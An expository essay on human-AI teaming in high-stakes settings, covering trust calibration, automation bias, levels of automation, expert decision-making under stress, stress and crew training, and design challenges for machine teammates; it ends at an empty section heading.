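# Machine partners in high-stakes teams: teammates or tools

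## What it means to share a decision with a machine

Researchers use the term human-AI teaming for people and AI systems that work together and depend on each other to reach a common goal. The field grew out of about forty years of research on how people work with automation. Researchers still disagree about whether a machine that helps make decisions is a teammate or a tool. The disagreement matters most where people decide quickly and lives depend on the result, as in emergency medicine, aviation, military command and disaster response. A *joint decision* is one to which both a person and a machine contribute, whoever has the final say.

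In an invented case, a man of 58 comes into an emergency department with severe chest pain, and his electrocardiogram looks like a heart attack. The doctor is about to order a drug that dissolves blood clots. A diagnostic program has processed the electrocardiogram, his blood pressure and the nurse's notes, and it displays a diagnosis she had not considered, a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Such a tear can look much like a heart attack, and the drug may kill him if he has one. A scan would settle the matter, but it would delay treatment by minutes, and if the aorta is intact, heart muscle would die in that time. Only the doctor can sign the order, but once she weighs the program's diagnosis, the decision is a joint one.

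The doctor's trust in the program is separate from her reliance on it. *Trust* is the attitude that a partner will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose something. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, uses a similar definition from research on trust between people, which describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the machine's output. The doctor might distrust the program and order the scan anyway, because hospital rules require it or because she fears having to explain why she ignored a warning. She might also trust the program and still give the drug despite its warning.

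Her trust is *calibrated* if it matches the program's reliability, and researchers can calculate how well the two match. *Over-reliance* means accepting the output when it is wrong, as when she sends a man with a heart attack to the scanner. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the output when it is right, as when she gives the drug to a man with a torn aorta. Both terms depend on how the decision turned out. If a program is right nine times in ten, a doctor with perfectly calibrated trust will still follow it in the tenth case, when it is wrong. This counts as over-reliance even though she had good reason to follow it.

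*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The doctor would show it if she read the screen and then skipped checks she would otherwise have made, such as comparing the blood pressure in the two arms. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report for the US Air Force's laboratory, reviews the research on this bias. People tend to do better with a decision-support system when its recommendations are correct, but they become more likely to make the same mistake when it is wrong. A person who checks a machine is therefore a weaker safeguard than she appears, because her judgement is no longer independent of the machine's.

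*Complementarity*, the result everybody hopes for, means that person and machine together do better than either does alone. Suppose the doctor alone is right in 80 of 100 such cases and the program alone in 85. If the pair is right in 83, it has improved on the doctor but still falls short of complementarity.

### Levels of automation, and the line between automation and autonomy

The National Academies define the level of automation as the amount of control or authority that the AI system has for a given task. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, has ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made it the basis of a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

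At level 1, the program gives the doctor no help. At level 2, it lists every condition that fits the patient's symptoms, and the doctor chooses among them. At level 5, it selects a scan and books it once she approves. At level 7, it books the scan and stops the drug pump by itself, then informs her. At level 10, it decides and acts without regard to her.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a small engineering change, but it matters a lot to the person using the program. At level 5, the program waits for her approval, so nothing happens while she is busy with another patient. At level 6, it acts unless she vetoes it within a set time, so being too busy to respond has the same effect as consenting.

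A single number seldom describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The doctor's program is highly automated in the first two stages, since it collects and interprets the readings without her. It reaches level 4 in the third, where it suggests a single answer, and it carries out nothing. The level can also change during use. The National Academies call automation *adaptable* if the person can change the level and *adaptive* if it changes automatically, for instance when sensors indicate that the operator is overloaded. Whatever the level, Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When a program does the first reading of every heart tracing, the doctor's job becomes judging the program's readings.

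Some researchers argue that machines at the upper end of this scale are of a different kind. In their view, *automation* does a narrow job within limits its designers fixed in advance, while *autonomy* can respond to situations nobody programmed it for and has some authority to direct its own actions. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fighter pilot who readily trusts his life to an autopilot and treats it as one of the aircraft's controls. If he were asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his wingman, he would probably recoil, although in both cases a machine's decisions determine whether he comes home. He can predict and verify what the autopilot does, but he has to believe that the drone will protect him in situations neither has encountered before.

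The distinction is hard to maintain. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are deterministic and that it therefore lies "in the eye of the human beholder". Definitions of automation also conflict. The National Academies define automation as technology that works without continuous input from an operator, and they count full automation as autonomous. Two researchers writing for the Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society define it as technology that requires human supervision or control, so they class it as a tool. An autopilot that holds its course for six hours while a pilot monitors it fits both definitions.

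### Tool and teammate

A *tool* is a machine that a person operates and controls, with the person setting the goals and taking the initiative. A machine *teammate* is designed to hold a role, act on its own initiative and coordinate with people towards a shared goal.

If the diagnostic program is a tool, the doctor opens it when she wants it, and its only goal is to answer her query. Communication consists of her commands and its read-outs, and she is responsible for how she uses it. As a teammate, the program would have a standing job, such as monitoring for signs of internal bleeding while she attends to the patient's breathing, and it would interrupt her without being asked. It would need some representation of what she is trying to do, and she would need to know what it is and isn't monitoring. They would therefore need *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share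 and know that they share. Their work would also involve *interdependence*, meaning that each one's work depends on what the other does, so they must coordinate. The doctor would be relying on the program to detect the bleeding because nobody else would be looking for it.

Responsibility is a difficult criterion because the word can mean either having a duty or being answerable for an outcome. The National Academies would count an AI system as a team member provided it has its own role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. Responsibilities in this sense are duties, which engineers can assign to a machine, but assigning them doesn't settle who is answerable for a death. In the case above, the program volunteered its diagnosis, as a colleague might, but otherwise behaved like an instrument.

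The ideas of the machine as teammate and as tool are both older than the machines that could fulfil them. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a "colleague whose competence supplements your own". To show why this required faster interaction, he described a commander who submits a problem to a computer and gets twenty feet of paper back after the battle is over. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to improve the whole system formed by a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the teammate to Licklider and the tool to Engelbart, and calls the difference the field's original schism. This is a fair guide to who inspired whom, but the original papers don't divide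 so neatly. Licklider has people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years", and gives the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, so Tong goes further than he did in describing the partnership as co-equal. Engelbart used a human occupation to describe the computer, calling it the "clerk" of an architect working at a screen.

### Kinds of human-AI team

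Researchers have since run many experiments on what they call human-AI teaming, using quite different kinds of teams. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected 54 experiments from 53 papers dated before April 2025. They sorted the experiments using a scheme psychologists devised for human teams, based on how members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. Five types of team account for 42 of the 54 experiments.

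| Type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI recommends, then one person decides | Sorting photographs by what they show |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work at the same time and share the lead | Four people and an AI that suggests diagnoses and ventilates a simulated patient |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, in charge, and one AI go back and forth, usually because neither can finish alone | A drone searches for hostages, and a person can take over its controls |
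| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share the lead | Scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share the lead | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The emergency doctor and her program belong to the most common type, the AI assistant. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in this type is more than a tool, because the person could do the whole task without it and makes every final decision. They also ask which studies would remain if researchers applied their own definition strictly and required an AI that people perceive as a teammate and that has capabilities of its own. This would exclude the AI assistants and both equanimity types, in which person and machine do the same job. Together these account for 25 studies, or 46 per cent.

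The exact proportions deserve some caution. The search covered only papers with "human-AI team" or a variant in the title or keywords, so it missed work on "human-autonomy teams", and one author sorted the papers alone. Games were the most frequent application, and patient care hardly appeared. Whatever the exact percentages, a finding about shared leadership from a football video game is weak evidence about a doctor who reads a recommendation and then signs an order. Readers who see a claim that "human-AI teams" do well or badly should ask which kind of team the experimenters built.

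### Three questions under one heading

People who argue over whether machines are teammates or tools are often answering different questions. One question is what the machine is: which situations it can handle, whether it keeps any model of its partner, and whether it can be said to have a goal. The HFES researchers report that their colleagues disagree on this question. Some say present systems can't be teammates because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Others reply that search-and-rescue teams include dogs, which aren't required to have human cognition.

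Engineers also have to decide how the machine should behave, such as whether it should wait for instructions or interrupt. Its capabilities limit their options, but they can build either behavior into a simple system or a very capable one. The choice also depends on what helps the patient and who ought to be in control.

Another question is what people should call the machine. The *role label* is the word that introduces a machine to its users, such as "tool", "support" or "teammate", and a hospital can change it overnight without changing any code. In a passage that Tong quotes, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman urges a shift in "language, imagery, and metaphors" away from autonomous teammates, which is partly a request for a different label.

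The three questions need different evidence. Testing the machine by itself helps show what it is. Choosing a design requires comparing designs while people use them on the same task. Measuring the effect of a label requires experiments that keep the machine the same and change the label. Much of the confusion comes from definitions that mix these questions. The usual definition of human-AI teaming does this by making the user's perception of the AI as a teammate part of what the team is, so a persuasive label could make even a spreadsheet count as a teammate.

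### What makes a setting high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes here when there is little time, the information is uncertain and an error cannot be undone. Many serious decisions lack one of these conditions. A cancer specialist planning treatment over two weeks makes life-or-death decisions, but she has time to repeat a test, ask a colleague and look into why the program's recommendation differs from hers. The emergency doctor has no time for the independent check that would protect her from automation bias. Because the information is uncertain, nobody in the room can tell whether the program is right when she has to choose. She also cannot try the program's advice and see what happens, because the drug cannot be removed once it is given.

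People in such jobs had ways of coping long before they had the program. Experienced ones often recognise a situation as typical and mentally test the first action it suggests, which psychologists call a *recognition-primed decision*. The doctor did this when she saw a heart attack and reached for the usual drug. *Stress exposure training* also prepares people by explaining stress, teaching them skills for coping with it and then having them practise the task under rising stress. *Crew resource management*, which airlines first developed for the cockpit, trains crew members to communicate, monitor one another and challenge a colleague who may be wrong.

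## How experts judge under stress and what rehearsal changes

Textbooks on decision making usually describe a person who lists the options, scores each one against every relevant criterion and picks the highest total. In 1985, researchers working under a US Army contract studied fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, to learn whether experienced people do anything like this when they have seconds to decide and lives depend on the result.

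*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking what the officer had noticed, known and considered at each point. The 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak) contained 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. In 61 per cent, the commander was about to lose control of the fire or somebody's life was in danger.

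The officers rarely described themselves as choosing. At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 per cent, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They compared options at 18 points, just under 12 per cent. At the other 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response.

Nearly half of the decisions in which commanders compared options came from one fire, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points there, against 10 of 134 elsewhere. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, but they had more time than commanders at the other fires and made many of their decisions in groups over several hours. Excluding this fire raises the share of decisions made by recognition to 87 per cent (117 of 134).

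### How a recognition-primed decision works

A commander who arrives at a fire takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke, the age of the building and the direction of the wind, and matches them to a type of fire, which Klein and colleagues call a prototype. The officers they studied had attended so many fires that individual ones had merged in memory, and a particular earlier incident guided a decision only three times. In one case, an officer saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back.

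Once the commander recognises the type of situation, he also knows roughly what is causing what, which goals are realistic and what should happen next. An action that usually works also comes to mind. If the case fits the type well, he gives the order. If something about the case is unusual and he has a few seconds, he first imagines carrying out the action to test whether it would work.

One commander found a driver unconscious in a wrecked car with no working doors. His crew shouted for the hydraulic cutters, which were standard procedure, but he noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports, so the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He pictured how they would support the driver's back and at what angle they would turn the body. He ran through the whole movement at least twice before giving the order, and the plan worked.

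When the imagined action fails, the commander modifies it or turns to the next one. Another officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down across the supports of a road sign. He rejected the standard harness because it fastens from the front, so the crew would have had to turn her over. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and couldn't think of a simple way to use it differently. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He worked through all this in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

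The officer took the first action that seemed good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Recognition gave him a workable option at every moment, but not the best one, because ropes had gone out of use as rescue tools.

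Experts can also recognize from experience when the prototype is wrong. An officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at the apparent source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit the pattern of a typical house fire. The emergency doctor treating an apparent heart attack has the same protection only if something about the patient strikes her as wrong for a heart attack.

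Relying on recollections weakens the evidence, because people have limited insight into their own thinking and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. To try to avoid suggesting their conclusion to the officers, the researchers asked about deliberate comparison first and turned to other explanations only when an officer couldn't describe one. They didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. They also didn't set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, and they found some errors. The 81 per cent therefore estimates how often experts relied on recognition, but not how often they were right to do so.

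### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reason to doubt that expert intuition is usually right. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about the next candidate. He later built a career on experiments that showed errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts who used it successfully. The two spent several years trying to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

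Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, accept Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition: a cue in the situation retrieves something from memory, which supplies the answer. For intuition to be skilled, the environment must contain cues that are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

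Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the cues they used. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues are regular because infections affect babies in similar ways. The nurses can learn them because they see many sick infants and soon find out which ones had an infection. One of the researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a course for new staff.

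Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of these experts, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Large historical developments depend on too many accidents to give reliable early signs. Forecasters also wait years to learn the result, and by then other events have made it hard to tell why a forecast failed. More years in the job can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

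The nurse and the forecaster may feel equally sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can't tell whether their own intuition came from skill or from a rough shortcut. To judge an intuition, they recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it.

Most professions fall between these two. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of expertise that lists physicians among both the professionals who perform well and those who perform badly, depending on the task. They call this *fractionated expertise*. The emergency doctor has probably seen hundreds of heart attacks and only a few torn aortas. Once a patient goes to another ward, she may never hear whether her diagnosis was right. Her intuition could therefore be excellent for heart attacks and weak for torn aortas, which resemble them, and she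 would be unable to tell from experience where it stops being reliable.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients.

These conditions also help explain where formulas have beaten experts. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, statistical or other mechanical rules did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the advantage to formulas using weak cues more consistently than people do. The formulas were far simpler than a modern diagnostic program, and the studies pitted them against clinicians, so the results don't show how well a clinician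 would decide with a formula's help.

### What acute stress does to judgement

Recognising a familiar situation takes little effort. It takes much more to imagine how an action will unfold or to work out why a situation has stopped making sense, because these tasks need *working memory*, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. Stress can reduce working memory, so it can leave an expert's first impression intact while weakening the ability to check it.

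Researchers who study pilots distinguish two reactions to a sudden event. *Startle* is the response to something abrupt and threatening, such as a loud bang. The person blinks and flinches within about a tenth of a second, and if the threat continues, the heart speeds up and the body releases the stress hormone cortisol. *Surprise* is the response to something that doesn't fit what the person expected, whether or not it is frightening. A display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling him. In theory, both should slow thinking, startle because it draws attention to the threat and surprise because the pilot has to work out a new explanation.

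Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, studied 26 professional pilots, who each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator. On one flight, lightning struck with a flash and a clap of thunder. On another, a piece of cargo broke loose and threw the aircraft's nose up. Two flights were uneventful. While flying, the pilots heard a number in their headsets every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been.

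Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant relationship with speed. This supports the idea that startle uses up mental capacity, at least during the half minute the researchers measured after the event. It is weaker evidence that surprise does no harm, because the sample was small and pilots who volunteer for such an experiment expect something to happen, which makes real surprise hard to produce. The pilots also gave their ratings afterwards, so a pilot who noticed himself struggling might have remembered being more startled than he was.

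Stress also narrows attention. People concentrate on whatever seems most threatening or urgent and miss other things. This can help if the threat is what matters, but is dangerous if the important information is elsewhere. A doctor watching a patient's blood pressure fall may not hear the nurse report that it differs between the two arms.

Communication suffers partly for the same reason. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?*, found that people under stress thought more about their own part of the task and less about the team's, and that their teams did worse. A person under stress may not pass on information a colleague needs, or ask for help, even though they are no less willing to cooperate.

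How much an emergency affects people depends on how urgent it is and how well they know the job. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, had 27 trainee pilots fly a familiar single-engine aircraft in a simulator. The trainees faced a brief instrument failure and a more urgent event, a sudden tailwind that stalled the aircraft. They strayed further from their assigned speed, height and heading during the stall (0.073 on a combined error index) than during the instrument failure (0.064), but their heart rates hardly differed. Their anxiety rose above its pre-experiment level by the same amount after both events. In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and the urgent event, an engine failure, had much larger effects on their flying, heart rate and anxiety.

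Peng and colleagues infer that familiarity protects pilots from the effects of urgency. This is plausible, but the experiments can't isolate the effect of familiarity because the trainees, the aircraft and the urgent event all changed together. Some of the extra error in the index also comes from the event itself, since a stall throws an aircraft off its speed and height whatever the pilot does.

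### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system combining radar, computers and weapons, and Kahneman and Klein describe it as one of the most advanced in the navy. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai while the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes later, the captain fired two missiles.

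The system's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recordings with the crew's accounts and concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The crew had expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

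In Klein's terms, the crew had recognised a prototype. The officer in the burning house escaped because he noticed cues that didn't fit, but the reports that reached the captain of the *Vincennes* made the wrong prototype seem to fit. He relied on colleagues to read the consoles, so his decision could be no better than what they told him. The design of the displays contributed, because they gave altitude as a number and operators had to compare successive readings, in a noisy room during a battle, to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Kahneman and Klein's second condition was also unmet, since hardly anyone gets repeated practice, with feedback, at telling an airliner from a fighter during a gunfight.

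The navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers worked on displays suited to how officers actually decide, and on training for crews. The shootdown also led about thirty researchers who had separately studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and other experts to meet in 1989 and look for what their findings had in common. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected the TADMUS results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), much of which is about how to rehearse.

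### Rehearsing under stress

James Driskell and Joan Johnston set out stress exposure training in that book. They adapted it from stress inoculation training, a therapy that the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed for people with anxiety. Their version has three phases, which an emergency department might use as follows.

In the first phase, an instructor tells the doctor that under stress her heart will race and she will probably fixate on one monitor, and that these reactions are common among doctors. Knowing this gives her a reason to take the training seriously and makes the sensations less alarming when they come.

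In the second phase, she learns coping skills and practises them without pressure. She might learn to slow her breathing, to scan every monitor in a fixed order, and to notice a thought such as "I'm going to lose him" and return to the task. In the third phase, she treats simulated patients under increasing stress. An early case might have only a time limit, while later ones add alarms, interruptions and a second patient.

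Trainees benefit from learning coping skills before they face heavy stress, because stress interferes with learning as well as performance. A trainee who enters a chaotic exercise before she can cope with it may learn little except that she fails in chaos. Raising the stress in steps lets her see that her skills work and lets instructors see at which step those skills fail.

Saunders, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies of the older method, covering 1,837 participants. The training reduced anxiety and, to a lesser extent, improved performance under stress. This is good evidence that the training helps. But because it began as a therapy for anxious people, the average result may not apply to experienced surgeons or pilots, who have already learned to cope with a good deal of stress, since those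 who couldn't cope have left the job.

A hospital also can't rehearse every kind of stress its staff will meet. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?*, trained people to do a task under one source of stress, then tested them under a different one and on a new task. The benefits carried over in both cases, which suggests that people learn something general about managing their reactions. But these were laboratory tasks, and the volunteers knew that nobody would die if they did badly.

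### Training the crew

Even with perfect control of his own stress, the *Vincennes* captain could still have received false reports. Airlines had come to a similar conclusion about cockpits ten years earlier. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low, but they never made the captain understand how little time was left. The engines stopped and the aircraft crashed, killing ten people. The crew had the skill to fly the aircraft and the information needed to land in time.

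Crew resource management grew out of accidents like this one. Trainees practise stating a concern directly, repeating it if the captain doesn't respond, and suggesting what to do. They learn to read instructions back so the speaker can catch mistakes. Captains practise asking for doubts before they announce a decision, because a junior officer who has heard the decision is less likely to object. Instructors then review the exercise with the crew, often using a recording.

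Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues (2008), in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?*, combined the results of many studies of team training in general. On average, trained teams knew more about teamwork, had better attitudes toward it, coordinated better and performed better. Ashley Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Saving Lives*, combined 129 studies of team training in health care. Staff learned from the training and changed how they behaved at work, and results for hospitals and patients also improved.

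The evidence for team training is strongest for effects seen during training and soon after it. Hospitals often measure results before and after a programme with no comparison group, so other improvements made at the same time may explain some of the change. In aviation, fatal accidents are too rare to compare crash rates between crews with and without the training. The argument that training saves lives in the air therefore depends on better behaviour in simulators and on accidents in which crews did not behave that way.

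### When pilots know what is coming

Rehearsal can also produce skill that works only under rehearsed conditions. Airline pilots regularly practise the same required emergencies in a simulator, and they usually know which one is next. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three of these events: an aerodynamic stall, low-altitude wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came without warning.

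The recognition-primed model helps to explain this. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail in a drill practises responding to the failure but not recognising it, and in a real emergency recognition comes first. A crew that practised only with a machine that never failed would likewise get no practice at recognising its failures.

Landman and five colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. They gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. All of them flew 14 short runs with the same kinds of engine and rudder failures. Ten pilots learned in advance what would fail and how to respond, then repeated the same failure several times. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and often the side that failed. These pilots knew only that something would go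 wrong when they started each pair of runs.

The test combined familiar problems into a landing that nobody had practised. The right engine gradually lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The working engine pushed the aircraft to one side, and as the aircraft slowed to land, its controls became too weak to correct this. A pilot who understood the problem could keep the speed up or use less power on the working engine.

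Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power in response to the loss of control, which made it worse. When their speed fell to 80 knots, pilots in the predictable group had the working engine at 56 per cent of full throttle on average, compared with 19 per cent in the varied group.

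During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures. An instructor watching only the practice would probably have preferred the predictable drill because it looked smoother, even though it taught less. In the test, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly they correctly named the failures, but they did differ in how they handled the aircraft. The varied group also rated the events as easier to understand. Landman and colleagues think dealing with varied failures taught these pilots the principle behind them.

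The groups of pilots did equally well when they faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that gave false readings. Varied practice had helped with new problems involving uneven thrust, but there was no sign that it had made pilots better at handling surprises in general. Although the groups were small, a difference between nine and two out of ten is hard to dismiss as luck. The test came shortly after the practice, so it is unknown how long the benefit would last, and people lose skills they seldom use. The researchers changed both predictability and variety, so they can't tell which mattered more.

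### What a team gains from rehearsing together

The officer in the burning house told his crew to leave and could not have explained why. They went, but his skill would have been of little use if they had stopped to argue. People who have trained together have some idea of when to obey at once and when to ask a question. They have heard each other sound worried about small problems and calm about serious ones, and they know who goes quiet when overloaded.

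A team also builds common ground about the task. After enough exercises, a nurse who sees the doctor reach for the clot-dissolving drug knows which diagnosis the doctor has in mind and what evidence would count against it, so she can report the one reading that matters without being asked. This helps under stress, when people have little attention to spare for explaining themselves.

Rehearsal also gives people permission to disagree. In a *premortem*, a method that Klein developed and Kahneman also supports, team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out reasons first and everyone else follows, so people can raise doubts as part of the exercise instead of having to challenge the plan uninvited. Discussion after a simulated emergency also helps people speak up. For example, a doctor can learn that the nurse saw the problem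 a minute earlier and said nothing, and they can address that before the next patient. The discussion also provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition, about colleagues as well as the task.

When a doctor and a nurse rehearse together, each adjusts to the other and knows that the other has done the same. A diagnostic program can take part in the same exercise, and the doctor may come away with a better idea of when it interrupts and which patients it misdiagnoses. If the program then assesses the next patient exactly as it would have before the exercise, only the doctor has adjusted, much as a pilot learns how an aircraft handles. Designers of a machine teammate have to decide whether it must also be able to adjust to the doctor, or whether a team can do well when only its human members learn from practice.

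## The case for designing machines as teammates

Researchers who favour machine teammates usually start from interdependence. Once a machine does part of a job on its own initiative, the people around it need to know what it is doing to plan their own work. If they can't tell, the machine can endanger them even while doing its own part well.

Ice on an aircraft's wings can create this danger. If one wing collects more ice than the other, it produces less lift and the aircraft tends to roll. An autopilot keeps correcting the roll as the ice builds up, so the pilots may notice nothing until the autopilot nears its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, without knowing why. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) reports that silent compensation of this kind has played a part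 in several aviation incidents and accidents. A human co-pilot flying by hand would probably have mentioned the pull to one side much earlier.

### The ten challenges

Gary Klein, who had earlier studied the fireground commanders, and his four co-authors began with how people work together. In their account, each person enters a *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and keep coordination from breaking down. It commits people to put aside some of their own short-term aims, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and warn the others before they drop out. For example, a driver rushing somebody to hospital may turn on his hazard lights to warn other drivers that he will no longer behave as they expect. Partners must also be able to predict one another, influence one another's actions as conditions change, and maintain common ground.

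Technology can make common ground harder to maintain. During an army exercise that the researchers watched, an important event appeared on the staff's large shared display. The display didn't show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander had to do an aide's job and call one of his officers to check.

Klein, Woods and colleagues derived ten challenges for designers from these requirements. Four mainly concern common ground. A machine has to keep to the compact, which includes signalling when it can't do its part. It must also make its status and intentions obvious, interpret people's signals, and help direct their attention to what matters.

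It is difficult for a machine to maintain common ground with its human teammates. For example, an infusion pump in an operating theatre might give a drug that raises blood pressure, increasing the dose whenever the pressure drops. If the patient starts to bleed internally, the pump may hold the pressure near normal for a while, and the anaesthetist will see a reassuring number on the monitor. The pump would have to show the anaesthetist that it is giving more and more of the drug to get the same result. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed dose, but this takes no account of the situation, so the alarm tends to sound too early or too late. It would be a nuisance in an operation where high doses are routine, and a small patient might lose a dangerous amount of blood before it sounded.

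Two more challenges concern mutual predictability. People must be able to anticipate what the machine will do, and the machine needs a good enough model of people's intentions, and of whether they are in difficulty, to anticipate what they will do. In a classic failure, flight management systems, the computers that guide an airliner along its route, often left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

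The need for predictability also limits how far a machine should adapt to its partner. If the emergency doctor's diagnostic program learned from rehearsals to interrupt her less when she was busy, she could no longer assume that its silence meant it had found nothing. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operators, the more reluctant they may be to adapt to it. The program would therefore have to show her what it had changed, and if it couldn't, she might be better off with one that always behaved the same way.

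Three challenges concern *directability*, meaning that people can change what the machine does as priorities change. The anaesthetist might need to cap the pump's dose for ten minutes while the surgeon repairs an artery, without reprogramming the pump or switching it off. The machine should also let people negotiate its goals. If the surgeon wants a lower blood pressure to reduce bleeding, a pump with a fixed target will work against her. The pump should display the conflict so that she and the anaesthetist can agree on a new target. The machine's planning software must also treat every plan as provisional, whereas traditional planners took in a set of goals and produced a plan as if it could cover every situation.

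The remaining challenge is to limit the time and effort that coordination takes. Every signal takes time to send and read, and people in an emergency have little to spare. Klein, Woods and colleagues think the machine should adapt to its operators' needs rather than the reverse.

They didn't claim that any machine met all these requirements, and in 2004 they wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact people make. They thought machines might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and missing nuances. Their evidence came from watching coordination fail, and they didn't run an experiment to test whether a machine that met more of the challenges would make a better partner.

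### Turning interdependence into a design

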